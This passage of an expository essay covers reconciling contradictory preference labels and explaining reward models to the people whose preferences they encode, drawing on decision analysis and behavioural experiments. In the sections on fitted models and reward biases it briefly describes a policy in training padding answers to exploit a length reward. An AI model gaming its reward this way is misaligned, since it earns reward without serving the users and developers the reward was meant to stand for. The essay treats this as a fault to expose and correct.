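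Reconciliation means showing her the three answers together and letting her decide. She may realise she was picturing a medical question when she compared accuracy with sources, and change the five to an eight. Or she may keep the five and change one of the others. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, call this consistency restoration and warn that withdrawing one statement can undermine the credibility of the whole analysis, because it suggests that some inputs were wrong without showing that the rest are right. They also note that software can find the smallest set of statements to delete, but these may be the ones the client feels surest of.

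An analyst can prevent contradictions by telling the client, before each new question, which answers would agree with the earlier ones. Salo and Hämäläinen call this consistency preservation. In this case only an eight would agree. A client who is told this will probably say eight, and the analyst will never learn that the client would otherwise have said five.

The analyst can also leave the contradiction unresolved and work with a range of admissible weights. Salo and Hämäläinen call methods that accept this kind of incomplete information "preference programming". Here, dropping each of the client's answers in turn gives three sets of weights, and the analyst can admit those three and every mixture of them. Across this range, having sources is worth between five and eight points of accuracy. Under any admissible weights, therefore, an answer with sources beats an equally long one without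 them that is two points more accurate. The analyst does not need to ask the client to resolve the contradiction to make that choice.

Suppose one answer is 90 per cent accurate with sources and another is 96 per cent accurate without. The first scores higher under some admissible weights and the second under others. The analyst can then ask more questions or apply a decision rule, such as choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss could be at most 0.018 for the first answer and 0.034 for the second, so this rule selects the first. Salo and Hämäläinen advise groups to agree on a rule beforehand, because members may otherwise argue for whichever rule picks their favourite.

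Finally, the formula may have the wrong form. Perhaps the client values sources more in an inaccurate answer, where they help readers catch mistakes. If she imagined an answer that was 60 per cent accurate when she compared accuracy with sources, and one that was 95 per cent accurate when she compared length with sources, all three of her ratios could be right. The analyst can check by asking her to compare length with sources again at 60 per cent accuracy. If the ratio changes, her preferences violate preferential independence and the analyst has to change the formula.

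### A cycle that equal scores conceal

Suppose an annotator compares three answers to the same question. Answer A is 90 per cent accurate and 200 words long, B is 92 per cent accurate and 400 words long, and C is 94 per cent accurate and 600 words long. She prefers A to B and B to C, because two points of accuracy seem too few to justify 200 more words. When she compares C with A, she focuses on the four-point gap in accuracy and picks C, so her preferences form a cycle.

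A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these three labels gives all three answers the same score. The three gaps, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), always sum to zero, so the model can widen one only by narrowing another. With equal scores, each label has a probability of one half and the average penalty is 0.69. Gaps of 1, 1 and −2 would fit the first two labels better but the third much worse, raising the average penalty to 0.92.

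The answers would also get equal scores if the annotator had no preference and chose at random, if a large group split evenly on every pair, or even if a thousand annotators all had the same cyclic preferences. In the last case, a developer could detect the cycle from the raw labels, because each pair would split 1,000 to 0 where the model predicts an even split. But a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that people don't care which answer they get, and with one label per pair, the raw labels would add little.

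An analyst would show her the three answers together and ask whether she can rank them. She may say that she had been ignoring small differences in accuracy and would put C first now that she sees them add up. She may decide that four points of accuracy don't justify 400 extra words and put A first. If she instead stands by all three choices, the developer would need a model that takes both answers in a pair and predicts the choice directly, because no formula that gives each answer a single score can represent a cycle.

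In 1969, Amos Tversky found that undergraduates often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The students endorsed this rule when he pointed it out to them.

### Students reconsider their investments

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested what people do when they see their own contradictions. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make 37 hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Many of the choices presented the same gamble in different forms. For example, one screen might show two 50 per cent chances in a row, while another showed the resulting probabilities of 25 per cent. A student who chose the riskier investment on one screen and the safer one on the other broke a rule of expected utility theory, the standard theory of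 rational choice under risk.

The software then showed students each contradictory pair and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match could pick either one for both screens. They could also change their minds and keep both choices, or swap them. When choices formed a cycle, the software invited students to rank the options, and they could tick a box to decline.

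The researchers mixed the contradictions with placebo items, which were pairs of choices that already agreed. Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 returned and repeated the whole procedure. These students revised their choices to agree in 46.0 per cent of contradictory pairs, and changed only 1.9 per cent of the placebo pairs. The share of possible cycles that they produced fell from 38.1 per cent at the start to 5.3 per cent at the end of the second session. Other contradictions fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent.

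Some of the improvement wore off between sessions. Contradictions other than cycles rose from 11.0 per cent at the end of the first session to 15.1 per cent at the start of the second. Answers that are consistent within a session may also change by the next. Benjamin and colleagues checked whether students made the same choices in both sessions, and the share that matched rose from 68.1 per cent before reconsideration to 72.2 per cent after it. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, but even among those who faced the same sums, the share rose only from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. Reconsidering seems to have brought students closer to settled preferences, but by much less than the fall in contradictions suggests.

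When students explained why they had revised an answer, they said in 46 per cent of responses that their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38 per cent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The second reason fits the view that people construct preferences as they answer. When students explained why they had left a contradiction alone, they said in 57 per cent of responses that the situations really were different, and in 25 per cent that some of the options were equally good.

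Students violated one rule, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual choices, about as often at the end (14.2 per cent) as at the start (13.9 per cent). Under this rule, a student choosing between a safe and a risky investment at age 50 should choose the same way whether or not they turned down another safe investment at 35. Perhaps people measure later results against the safe return they gave up, and see nothing wrong in doing so. But the researchers' model based on this idea predicted that students would take more risk after turning down the safe investment, and roughly as many took less risk as took more.

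### Endorsing the rules first

An experimenter who points out a contradiction may seem to be imposing a rule that participants never accepted. To address this, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first explained six rules with coloured circles and asked participants whether they wanted each rule used to make choices for them. Their answers could affect their pay, because an accepted rule might later be used to select a gamble for them. Participants then chose between gambles themselves. If their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

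In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each rule, but accepting a rule didn't make them any less likely to break it. When shown where their choices broke a rule they had accepted, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent, and did neither in just over a third.

The experiment also included six control rules that reversed the real ones. The reverse of transitivity, for example, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants accepted these rules only about 10 per cent of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything. The few who accepted a reversed rule and then broke it had the same chance to reconcile. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) gives the counts used to calculate the following percentages.

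| Response to a conflict | Real rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choice to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Anything else, mostly no change | 41% | 44% |

People changed a choice to obey a rule that the experimenters had designed to be unappealing 20 per cent of the time. These participants were unusual, because most people had rejected the reversed rules at the outset. Still, the 20 per cent is a reason not to treat all of the 47 per cent as corrections of mistakes.

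Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that people changed their choices significantly more often to fit the real version of a rule than the reversed one for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are on offer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up, which tested a different rule, independence, people changed 31 per cent of conflicting choices to fit the rule and 31 per cent to fit its reverse.

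Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations, against 7 per cent for the reversed rule. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. The online participants may not have read the rules closely, since 78 per cent accepted the real rule and 51 per cent accepted its reverse, so at least 29 per cent must have accepted both.

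For the other four rules, Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people regard violations as mistakes, which is weaker than evidence that people regard them as correct. Hardly anyone accepted the reverse of one rule, consistency, which left almost nothing to compare it with. Three of the others involve gambles within gambles, and people may fail to recognise a violation even when shown one. Bayle and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they also interpret violations of independence as a rejection of the rule. The two explanations call for different responses, because a clearer presentation might help people who can't see that a choice breaks a rule but would make no difference to people who reject the rule.

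### People who stand by their choices

Independence has been disputed since 1953, when the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of problems to challenge it. In the first, one option pays £1 million for certain. The other pays £5 million with a 10 per cent chance, £1 million with an 89 per cent chance and nothing with a 1 per cent chance. The second problem removes an 89 per cent chance of £1 million from both options. Independence requires the same choice in both problems, because what the two options share should not matter. But many people take the certain million in the first problem and the chance of £5 million in the second.

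In 1974 Slovic and Tversky showed people an argument against the choices they had made and let them choose again. Violations of the rule persisted, but the study had only 29 participants and used imaginary sums of money. According to Bayle and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse have since found the same result in two much larger studies. Benjamin and colleagues describe a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky, in which participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the rule as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most followed it.

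In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) adapted Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to give people a fairer chance to reject the rules. They left out the reversed rules because these might make the real ones look good by comparison. They showed participants all their choices under a rule at once and let everyone revise, including people who had rejected the rule or never broken it. They also used gambles in which a person might have a reason to break the rule.

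In one set, a single random draw determines the payoffs of three gambles. The first pays €24 with a 40 per cent chance and €5 otherwise, the second pays €14 with a 70 per cent chance and €3 otherwise, and the third always pays €9. The same draw can yield both the €24 and the €14. Someone who hates finding out that the other option would have paid more might choose the second over the first, the third over the second and the first over the third, and could explain each choice even though together they form a cycle.

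Herweg and colleagues found a violation they could clearly classify in a quarter of all response patterns from 237 participants. They judged about 70 per cent of these violations to be intentional and 30 per cent to be mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck had studied revisions only by people who accepted a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule.

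| Rule | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, people who first accepted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a gamble with worse chances throughout | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Treat gambles with identical chances alike | 75% | 45% |
| Ignore a payoff that both gambles share | 91% | 63% |

The classification may also overcount intentional violations. A violation counted as a mistake only if the person changed the choices and, at the end, let the rule choose for them. Someone who corrected every choice but preferred to keep choosing for themselves counted as neither. A violation counted as intentional if the person still broke the rule and rejected it at the end, even if they had changed nothing. In about 71 per cent of the intentional cases, the person had rejected the rule at the start and never changed that answer. Some of these people surely meant to reject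 the rule, but others may have been tired or indifferent.

The different gambles each team used help explain the conflicting results on transitivity. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one option was so clearly the best that a violation probably came from inattention. Herweg and colleagues used gambles that gave people a reason to choose in a cycle. A violation alone doesn't show whether someone was careless or had a reason for each choice. I therefore expect people to correct a cycle readily in the first case and often to defend it in the second.

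### Corrections made to please the experimenter

People who see their contradictions on a screen may remove them because they think the experimenter wants them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Placebo items address part of the problem, since the 1.9 per cent in the Cornell experiment shows that students didn't change choices merely because someone invited them to. But the placebo screens reported two choices that agreed, whereas the other screens said that the student had chosen one way "but in another question" had chosen the other. Benjamin and colleagues concede that "but" hints at an error and recommend "and". Matching letters on the options in different screens may have given a further hint.

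A placebo that uses answers that already agree can't show how people respond to implied criticism, because there is nothing to criticise. Benjamin and colleagues suggest two better controls. One is to give different options the same label, so that a pair of answers looks contradictory when it isn't. The other is to ask people whether they want to change a revised choice back to the original.

Students could also say they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. They gave this reason after 0.6 per cent of revisions and 2.6 per cent of the times they left a contradiction unchanged. Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on these figures because people may not notice or admit that they are trying to please.

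Reversed rules test whether people will follow anything the experimenter offers. They are less useful for testing whether a sensible rule has extra authority because it is simple and looks official. Presenting arguments on both sides, as in Slovic and Tversky's second experiment, makes it acceptable for people to disagree, but one argument may be better written than the other. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to match the rule, and people who made this change did so quickly. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the speed could reflect a strong preference, but it could also reflect deference.

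One way to avoid prompting people towards a particular rule is to let them revise their choices without mentioning any contradiction. Breig and Feldman, whose experiment Benjamin and colleagues describe, had people make 25 choices twice and then offered them the chance to change some, without telling them that they had contradicted themselves. An index of consistency with expected utility, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.68 to 0.76. The gain was modest, but it gives some idea of how much people will correct without such prompting.

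### Returning labels to annotators

All these experiments used gambles, and none had people reconsider judgements of AI outputs, so applying their results to preference labels is an extrapolation. Gambles have exact probabilities and payoffs, which let an experimenter prove that two choices conflict. But two labels on prose may seem to conflict only because the annotator noticed something the developer missed.

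Many contradictions aren't worth asking an annotator to resolve. If an annotator's label flips when the two answers swap places, the developer can collect labels in both orders and average them. If two answers are nearly equal in quality, an "about equal" button would record that with less effort than an interview. When two annotators disagree, neither has contradicted themselves, so neither has anything to reconcile.

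Contradictions about trade-offs are better candidates. The annotator whose preferences among three answers formed a cycle was ignoring small differences in accuracy, and she has probably done the same in hundreds of other labels. Correcting one of her labels would barely change the reward model, but her explanation might lead the developer to show the number of errors beside each answer or ask annotators to rate accuracy separately. Either change would affect every later label.

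Preference programming is one way to choose among these candidates. The client's contradictory answers left the value of sources anywhere between five and eight points of accuracy. If the policy's outputs with and without sources typically differ by two points of accuracy, the developer can leave the contradiction unresolved. If they typically differ by six, resolving it will change which outputs earn the higher reward. The developer needs to repeat this check during training because the difference may grow from two points to six.

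The developer could easily add placebo items by returning a consistent pair of labels for every contradictory pair, with the same neutral question about whether the annotator wants to change either label. Suppose annotators change 46 per cent of the contradictory pairs and 2 per cent of the others, as the Cornell students did. The developer would then know that they were responding to the contradiction, but not whether they were correcting a mistake or trying to look consistent. If they change 30 per cent of both kinds, their judgements are unstable, and the revised labels deserve no more trust than the originals. Recording the direction of the changes would also help, because annotators who always revise towards the developer's written guidelines may be guessing what the developer wants.

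The extra annotation time depends mostly on how the developer finds the contradictions. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs at a minute each, and the developer repeats 50 of them. If one in five repeats contradicts the original, the developer returns 10 contradictions, along with 10 placebos. At two minutes for each returned item, the repeats and the reconciliation add 90 minutes, or 9 per cent. Looking for cycles takes more time. Ten answers to one request make 45 pairs, whereas nine well-chosen comparisons can be enough to link all ten. The developer must also be able to reach the same annotator again, and contracts with labelling companies may not allow this.

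The Cornell sessions suggest how much time and money thorough reconciliation takes. Students received $40.25 a session and took between 53 and 73 minutes on average to complete a survey in which they made 37 choices and had the chance to revise them. A much less demanding version would let annotators change a label before they submit it. In an experiment by Gaudeul and Crosetto, which Benjamin and colleagues also describe, people could keep changing their choice for 20 seconds. Adding an option that was plainly worse than one of the others made people more likely to choose the better of the two at first, but not in their final choices.

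A developer could test the idea by randomly dividing annotators into three groups. One group would reconcile its contradictory labels, another would label the same pairs again, and the third would spend the same time labelling new pairs. The developer would then fit a reward model to each group's labels and measure how well it predicted choices the group made a few weeks later. Relabelling needs its own group because a second look may help even when nobody mentions a contradiction. The delay matters because the Cornell students became far more consistent within each session, but their choices in the two sessions grew only slightly more alike.

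## Showing people what a fitted model implies

Annotators could resolve every contradiction in their labels and still dislike the trade-offs in the model a developer fits to those labels. They can object only if someone shows them what the model implies, as Phillips did for Wilmot.

Suppose a developer fits an additive model to preference labels for the assistant's answers. The model's score rises by 0.05 for each percentage point of accuracy and by 0.001 for each word. The client from the earlier examples, who wants short answers, would object to the second figure if she understood it. An analyst can help her understand it in several ways, which reveal different errors.

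### Five displays of one model

The value curve for accuracy rises, as the client expects. The curve for length also rises, from 200 words to 800 and beyond any length a reader would tolerate, so she can see at once that it slopes the wrong way. Value curves make it easy to spot errors of direction and shape, such as a curve that keeps rising after the point where extra words should stop helping.

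Weight bars show how much each attribute can change the score over its whole range. Moving accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent adds 2.0 to the score, and moving length from 200 to 800 words adds 0.6, so accuracy accounts for 77 per cent of the total and length for 23 per cent. The client's own weights over the same ranges were 80 and 20 per cent, so the bars would reassure her even though the model rewards the long answers she wanted to penalise. The bars can reveal an attribute with far too much influence, but they need a label showing which end of each range scores higher.

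An indifference point, where a fitted model gives two answers the same score, shows how the model trades length against accuracy. The model gives 4.8 both to an answer that is 90 per cent accurate in 300 words and to one that is 82 per cent accurate in 700, so 50 extra words make up for one lost point of accuracy. The client values a point of accuracy at 60 words saved. At that rate, the second answer is worse by the equivalent of 880 words, 480 for the eight lost points and 400 for the extra length.

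The analyst can also use the model to rank answers the client already knows. Suppose the client prefers an answer that is 95 per cent accurate in 200 words to one that is 90 per cent accurate in 600 words, but the model scores the first 4.95 and the second 5.10. She can see from the ranking that something is wrong, but not what. However, because she is judging whole answers, she may also remember a reason for liking one of them that the model leaves out.

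Sensitivity analysis finds the weight at which the order reverses. The longer answer has 400 more words but loses 0.25 for being five points less accurate, so it ranks first only if each extra word adds more than 0.25/400, or 0.000625. Equivalently, the shorter answer ranks first if a point of accuracy offsets more than 80 extra words. A client who can't name an exact rate may still be sure whether it is above or below 80.

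This analysis is enough for choosing between these two answers, but a policy in training can also pad an answer without changing its accuracy. The padded version scores higher if each extra word adds any reward, so the threshold that matters in training is zero. A sensitivity analysis of a reward model therefore has to cover outputs that training could produce, as well as those people have already seen.

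### Why the exchange is easier to judge

The relative size of two coefficients depends on the units. If the developer measures length in words, coefficients of 0.05 for accuracy and 0.001 for length could easily lead someone to conclude that accuracy counts fifty times as much. If the developer measures it in hundreds of words, the length coefficient becomes 0.1, and length seems to count twice as much as accuracy, although every score is the same. The exchange rate between length and accuracy doesn't depend on the units, and it is easier to judge than a coefficient. Hardly anyone knows whether 0.001 is too much for a word, but any reader can say whether 400 words of padding make up for eight more false claims in every hundred.

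The exchange rate does not show how strongly the model favours one answer over another. At equal accuracy, 400 words of padding add 0.4 to the score, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the padded answer will win about 60 per cent of comparisons. If both coefficients were twice as large, the exchange rate would still be 50 words a point, but the padded answer would win 69 per cent. A developer should therefore show the win rate as well, and warn that 60 per cent is more harmful than it sounds. A policy that pads every answer gains 0.4 every time, so training can turn a slight tendency in the labels into a constant habit.

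The wording of the exchange can also influence the response. People who have to choose tend to favour the attribute that is easiest to defend, and few will defend padding against accuracy. The longer answers in the labelled data may also often have explained more, in which case the client's objection to padding would suggest that the model lacks an attribute, not just that a weight is wrong. The developer could show her one pair in which the extra words repeat the answer and another in which they explain it, and see whether she objects to both.

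### The crash rate in a driving reward

The closest precedent in AI is a review of reward functions that researchers wrote by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training cars to drive by reinforcement learning. They studied ten in detail and could calculate the total reward for a whole journey in nine of them.

They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher total reward, a ranking people can object to without understanding reinforcement learning.

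For a finer test, they applied the probability-equivalent method to each function. They calculated the probability of arriving safely, p, at which setting off earns the same total reward on average as staying parked. Suppose arriving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. Then 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p is 5/6, or five safe arrivals for every crash. If the journey is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the car drives 55 kilometres per crash. A car that crashes less often than that earns more reward on average by driving than by staying parked.

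Even the strictest of the nine functions would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 do. The estimate is rough, because they multiplied the crash rate for that age group by 37 to allow for alcohol, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

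A developer might defend a low crash penalty as a training aid, because a high one could teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its true level as the driving improves. The developer should then calculate the implied crash rate from the final penalty.

The same kind of comparison exposed a fault in a measure the researchers had considered themselves, which rewards a car for the proportion of its route it completes. On average, this gives the same reward to a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway as to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. The researchers would prefer the service that cancels for their own commutes, so a straight value curve for progress was wrong.

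All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward function by hand until the trained car behaved acceptably. How the car behaves also depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training, whereas the implied crash rate depends only on the reward function and the journeys compared.

### Faithful displays and usable displays

A display is faithful if it shows the model's behaviour accurately, so that changing an answer in the way it describes changes the score as predicted. It is usable if a person can understand it in the time available, work out from it what the model will prefer, and recognise when they disagree with those preferences. The implied crash rate meets both requirements for the journeys it compares. A complete list of a neural network's parameters is faithful but not usable.

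In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured how the two requirements conflict. They showed 51 people heat maps of the rewards on a five-by-five grid. Each map merged the squares into one to eight regions, and lost information if it merged squares with different rewards. They measured this loss, which they called distortion, as the average squared error in predicting a square's reward from its region. Participants then ranked features by importance and drew the best route they could.

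The more a map distorted the rewards, the less people understood. On the two grids tested, the rank correlations between distortion and understanding were −0.83 and −0.97 for the ranking task, and −0.68 and −0.63 for the route. Workload rose with map complexity on one grid (0.53), but the correlation on the other was not significant (0.23). In a second experiment, with 47 people and rewards attached to colours, rankings were still worse when distortion was higher, but routes were not significantly worse. The pictures in that experiment were more complicated, which may have made even accurate information hard to use.

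Maps could be simple without distorting much. At the same level of detail, maps that merged squares with similar rewards distorted less than maps that merged whole columns. A developer who has to simplify a reward model should therefore group considerations that the model treats alike, even if another grouping looks tidier.

Sanneman and Shah compared several kinds of explanation in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Stating the reward information directly worked well whether the function was simple or complex, although giving all or nearly all of it increased people's workload. Grouping features into broader ones was the next most effective method, and it reduced workload when the function was complex. For a rubric with 89 fitted weights, such as the one based on Anthropic's constitution, this suggests showing a few groups first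 and letting people expand them. However, the study's reward functions were additive and had explicit weights that could be shown to people. A neural reward model has no such weights.

Bars that divide a system's predicted reward into types seem to need some context. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people tried to understand a system playing a simple strategy game. Some saw the bars, some saw maps of what the system was attending to, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the system significantly better than the control group.

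### Checking a reward function against a ranking

Knox later worked on a display for people choosing between reward functions, described in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025). A person first ranks several stretches of behaviour, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely the reward function's ranking matches theirs. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

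Their illustration uses the driving rewards in the example above: 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the function ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient gives the one disagreement, over a 10 per cent risk of crashing, the same weight as it would give a disagreement about any other pair.

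Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning tried the display in a small grid game about finding food and water. The researchers told them that a domain expert had ranked 12 stretches of play, then asked them to choose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. Each participant did this for several pairs, under three conditions. A choice counted as successful if players trained with the chosen function performed better.

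| What participants saw | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Functions, coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

When shown only the functions, 55 per cent of participants did no better than chance, although all of them had done research in the field. An annotator without that training would presumably find raw coefficients at least as hard to interpret. Participants took about half as long when they had the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measurement left out the time needed to produce a ranking.

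Muslimani and colleagues generated the imaginary expert's ranking from the game's own performance measure, which they also used to decide which function trained better players. The coefficient therefore gave participants a strong hint about the right answer. The study is good evidence that people can use a summary of where a function goes wrong, but participants didn't have to notice a conflict with their own values.

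The coefficient also reflects only the behaviour included in the ranking. In this game, twelve stretches of play gave much the same results as 1,200, but written answers can differ in far more ways. Eight of the eleven participants preferred the version with the plot, and one explained that it showed exactly which stretches were out of order. A client would need that detail to judge whether a disagreement is trivial or dangerous.

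Another approach shows two versions of the same event, without the ranking. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) takes a stretch of behaviour, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and reports the average reward for each. If driving straight earns 4 and swerving earns 2, a viewer can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. The two numbers come directly from the function, so they accurately show how it scores that pair, but the viewer has to guess the general rule.

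To test how much the pairs convey, the researchers trained a neural network on 800 of them, using 46 handwritten features, to predict rewards for new behaviour. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 or less. No people took part, and nobody would study 800 pairs. What helps people may also differ from what helps the network. Keeping the stretches short hardly improved the network's predictions, but Wehner and colleagues point out that people can reason about only a few differences at a time.

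### Exchanges in a neural reward model

The example has a single exchange rate, 50 words for a point of accuracy, because its two coefficients are fixed. A neural reward model may have no single rate, since extra words may raise the score of one answer and lower that of another. The rate can also vary in an analyst's formula. With the curved value function for length described earlier, a point of accuracy was worth 40 words in one part of the range and 80 in another. When the rate varies, a developer can measure it at particular answers.

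Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2.00 to an answer with 20 factual claims, all correct. An editor adds 100 words that only repeat its content, and the score rises to 2.12. Starting again from the original, the editor makes one claim false, which lowers accuracy by five percentage points, and the score falls to 1.70. Each extra word added 0.0012 and each percentage point of lost accuracy subtracted 0.06, so for this answer 50 words of padding offset one percentage point. The editor can check this by adding 250 words of padding to the version with the false claim. If the two effects are additive, the score should return to about 2.00.

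Repeating this on a few hundred answers gives a distribution of rates. The median might be 50 words a point, with a far lower rate for medical answers and a far higher one for travel advice. A person can object to any of these rates or to the variation between them. If padding lowers the score of some answers, the developer should report those answers separately, because no amount of padding would make up for an error in them.

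The accuracy of the measurement depends on the edits. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also make it friendlier or remove a spelling mistake, and the change in score will include those effects. Reber and others developed one remedy, which is to rewrite each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels out much of the effect of rewriting itself.

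### Explanations in words

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) uses edits to test verbal explanations of a reward model. Its explainer reads a request and two answers, then describes behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one answer higher. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A description passes if adding the behaviour raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the second's. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer descriptions that pass this test.

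On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, between 38 and 48 per cent of the trained explainers' descriptions passed in both directions, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o without this training and 19 to 23 per cent for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. About a quarter would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. More than half of even the best explainer's descriptions failed in at least one direction, although some failures may be due to clumsy edits.

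The descriptions were much better at predicting which of the two original answers the reward model preferred, with 82 to 92 per cent accuracy. But a description can predict the preference by naming something that only accompanies the real cause. For example, "gives more detail" may predict the winner when the reward model is responding to length. A person reading such a description would easily understand it but object to the wrong thing.

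The researchers also looked for general tendencies in one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They reported that it favours plain, direct answers with little unnecessary commentary, but also that it rewards verbose padding. Both may be true for different requests, but a person can't learn from either finding how much padding offsets how much error, or when. Local exchanges would supply those figures.

Padding was one of six possible biases the researchers identified. Another was adding precise statements of uncertainty, which can make an answer seem more credible. This is a fault only if the stated uncertainty is badly calibrated. GPT-5.5 aggregated and filtered the candidate biases, and the researchers reviewed the AI-assisted material, without input from the people whose preferences the reward model represents.

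He and colleagues then used the biases to make new training pairs. They left the preferred answer unchanged, added a bias to the rejected one, and trained the reward model to keep choosing the preferred answer. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives benchmark scores before and after training (higher is better).

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
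|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Bias pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Bias pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Bias pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The first two benchmarks test resistance to superficial features, and the third tests the ability to judge answers in general. The bias pairs helped most on the first two, which suggests that the descriptions had identified real biases. But ordinary pairs produced more than half the improvement on RewardHackBench for all three models, and for Skywork the bias pairs gained only 0.4 points more. Two of the three models also became slightly worse at judging answers in general.

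An LLM judge, not a person, rated the quality of the explanations. There is therefore partial evidence that the explanations are faithful, but none that people can use them. Short descriptions in plain words are still a promising format.

### When an exact breakdown misleads

Researchers can also look inside the reward model and split its score exactly into one contribution from each part of the network. This works because the model's last step is a weighted sum of internal numbers, and each part adds something to those numbers. The contributions resemble an analyst's weight bars. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the parts with the largest contributions also have the largest effect when someone intervenes on them.

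While a model scored the preferred answer in a pair, Nadaf replaced one part's activity with its activity from when the model scored the rejected answer. He then measured how much the score changed. He did this for all 64 parts of two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, the 19-rating model built by Wang, Xiong and colleagues. The average rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing it was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, a part in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing its counterpart in the first layer changed the score by 30.3.

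Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a late component, whereas everything downstream depends on the early ones. He used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model, so the correlations could easily change with more data. Still, the result gives good reason not to treat contributions as causal effects. In the two-coefficient model they coincide, because changing an attribute changes its contribution and the score by the same amount. In a neural network, the contributions can add up exactly to the score and still mispredict how changing a component would affect it.

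The library's other tests are another reason for caution. Nadaf extracted internal directions that were supposed to represent concepts, added each to Skywork's internal activity, and found that both confidence and hedging raised the score, although they are near opposites. Verbosity raised it too. Yet when he compared pairs of written answers, Skywork gave lower scores to the longer and more confident versions. Each comparison used only two or three pairs, too few to settle which display is right. But comparing written answers is more relevant to someone deciding whether to object, because the policy will produce text. It is also more usable, since a client can't say whether layer 31 should have less influence.

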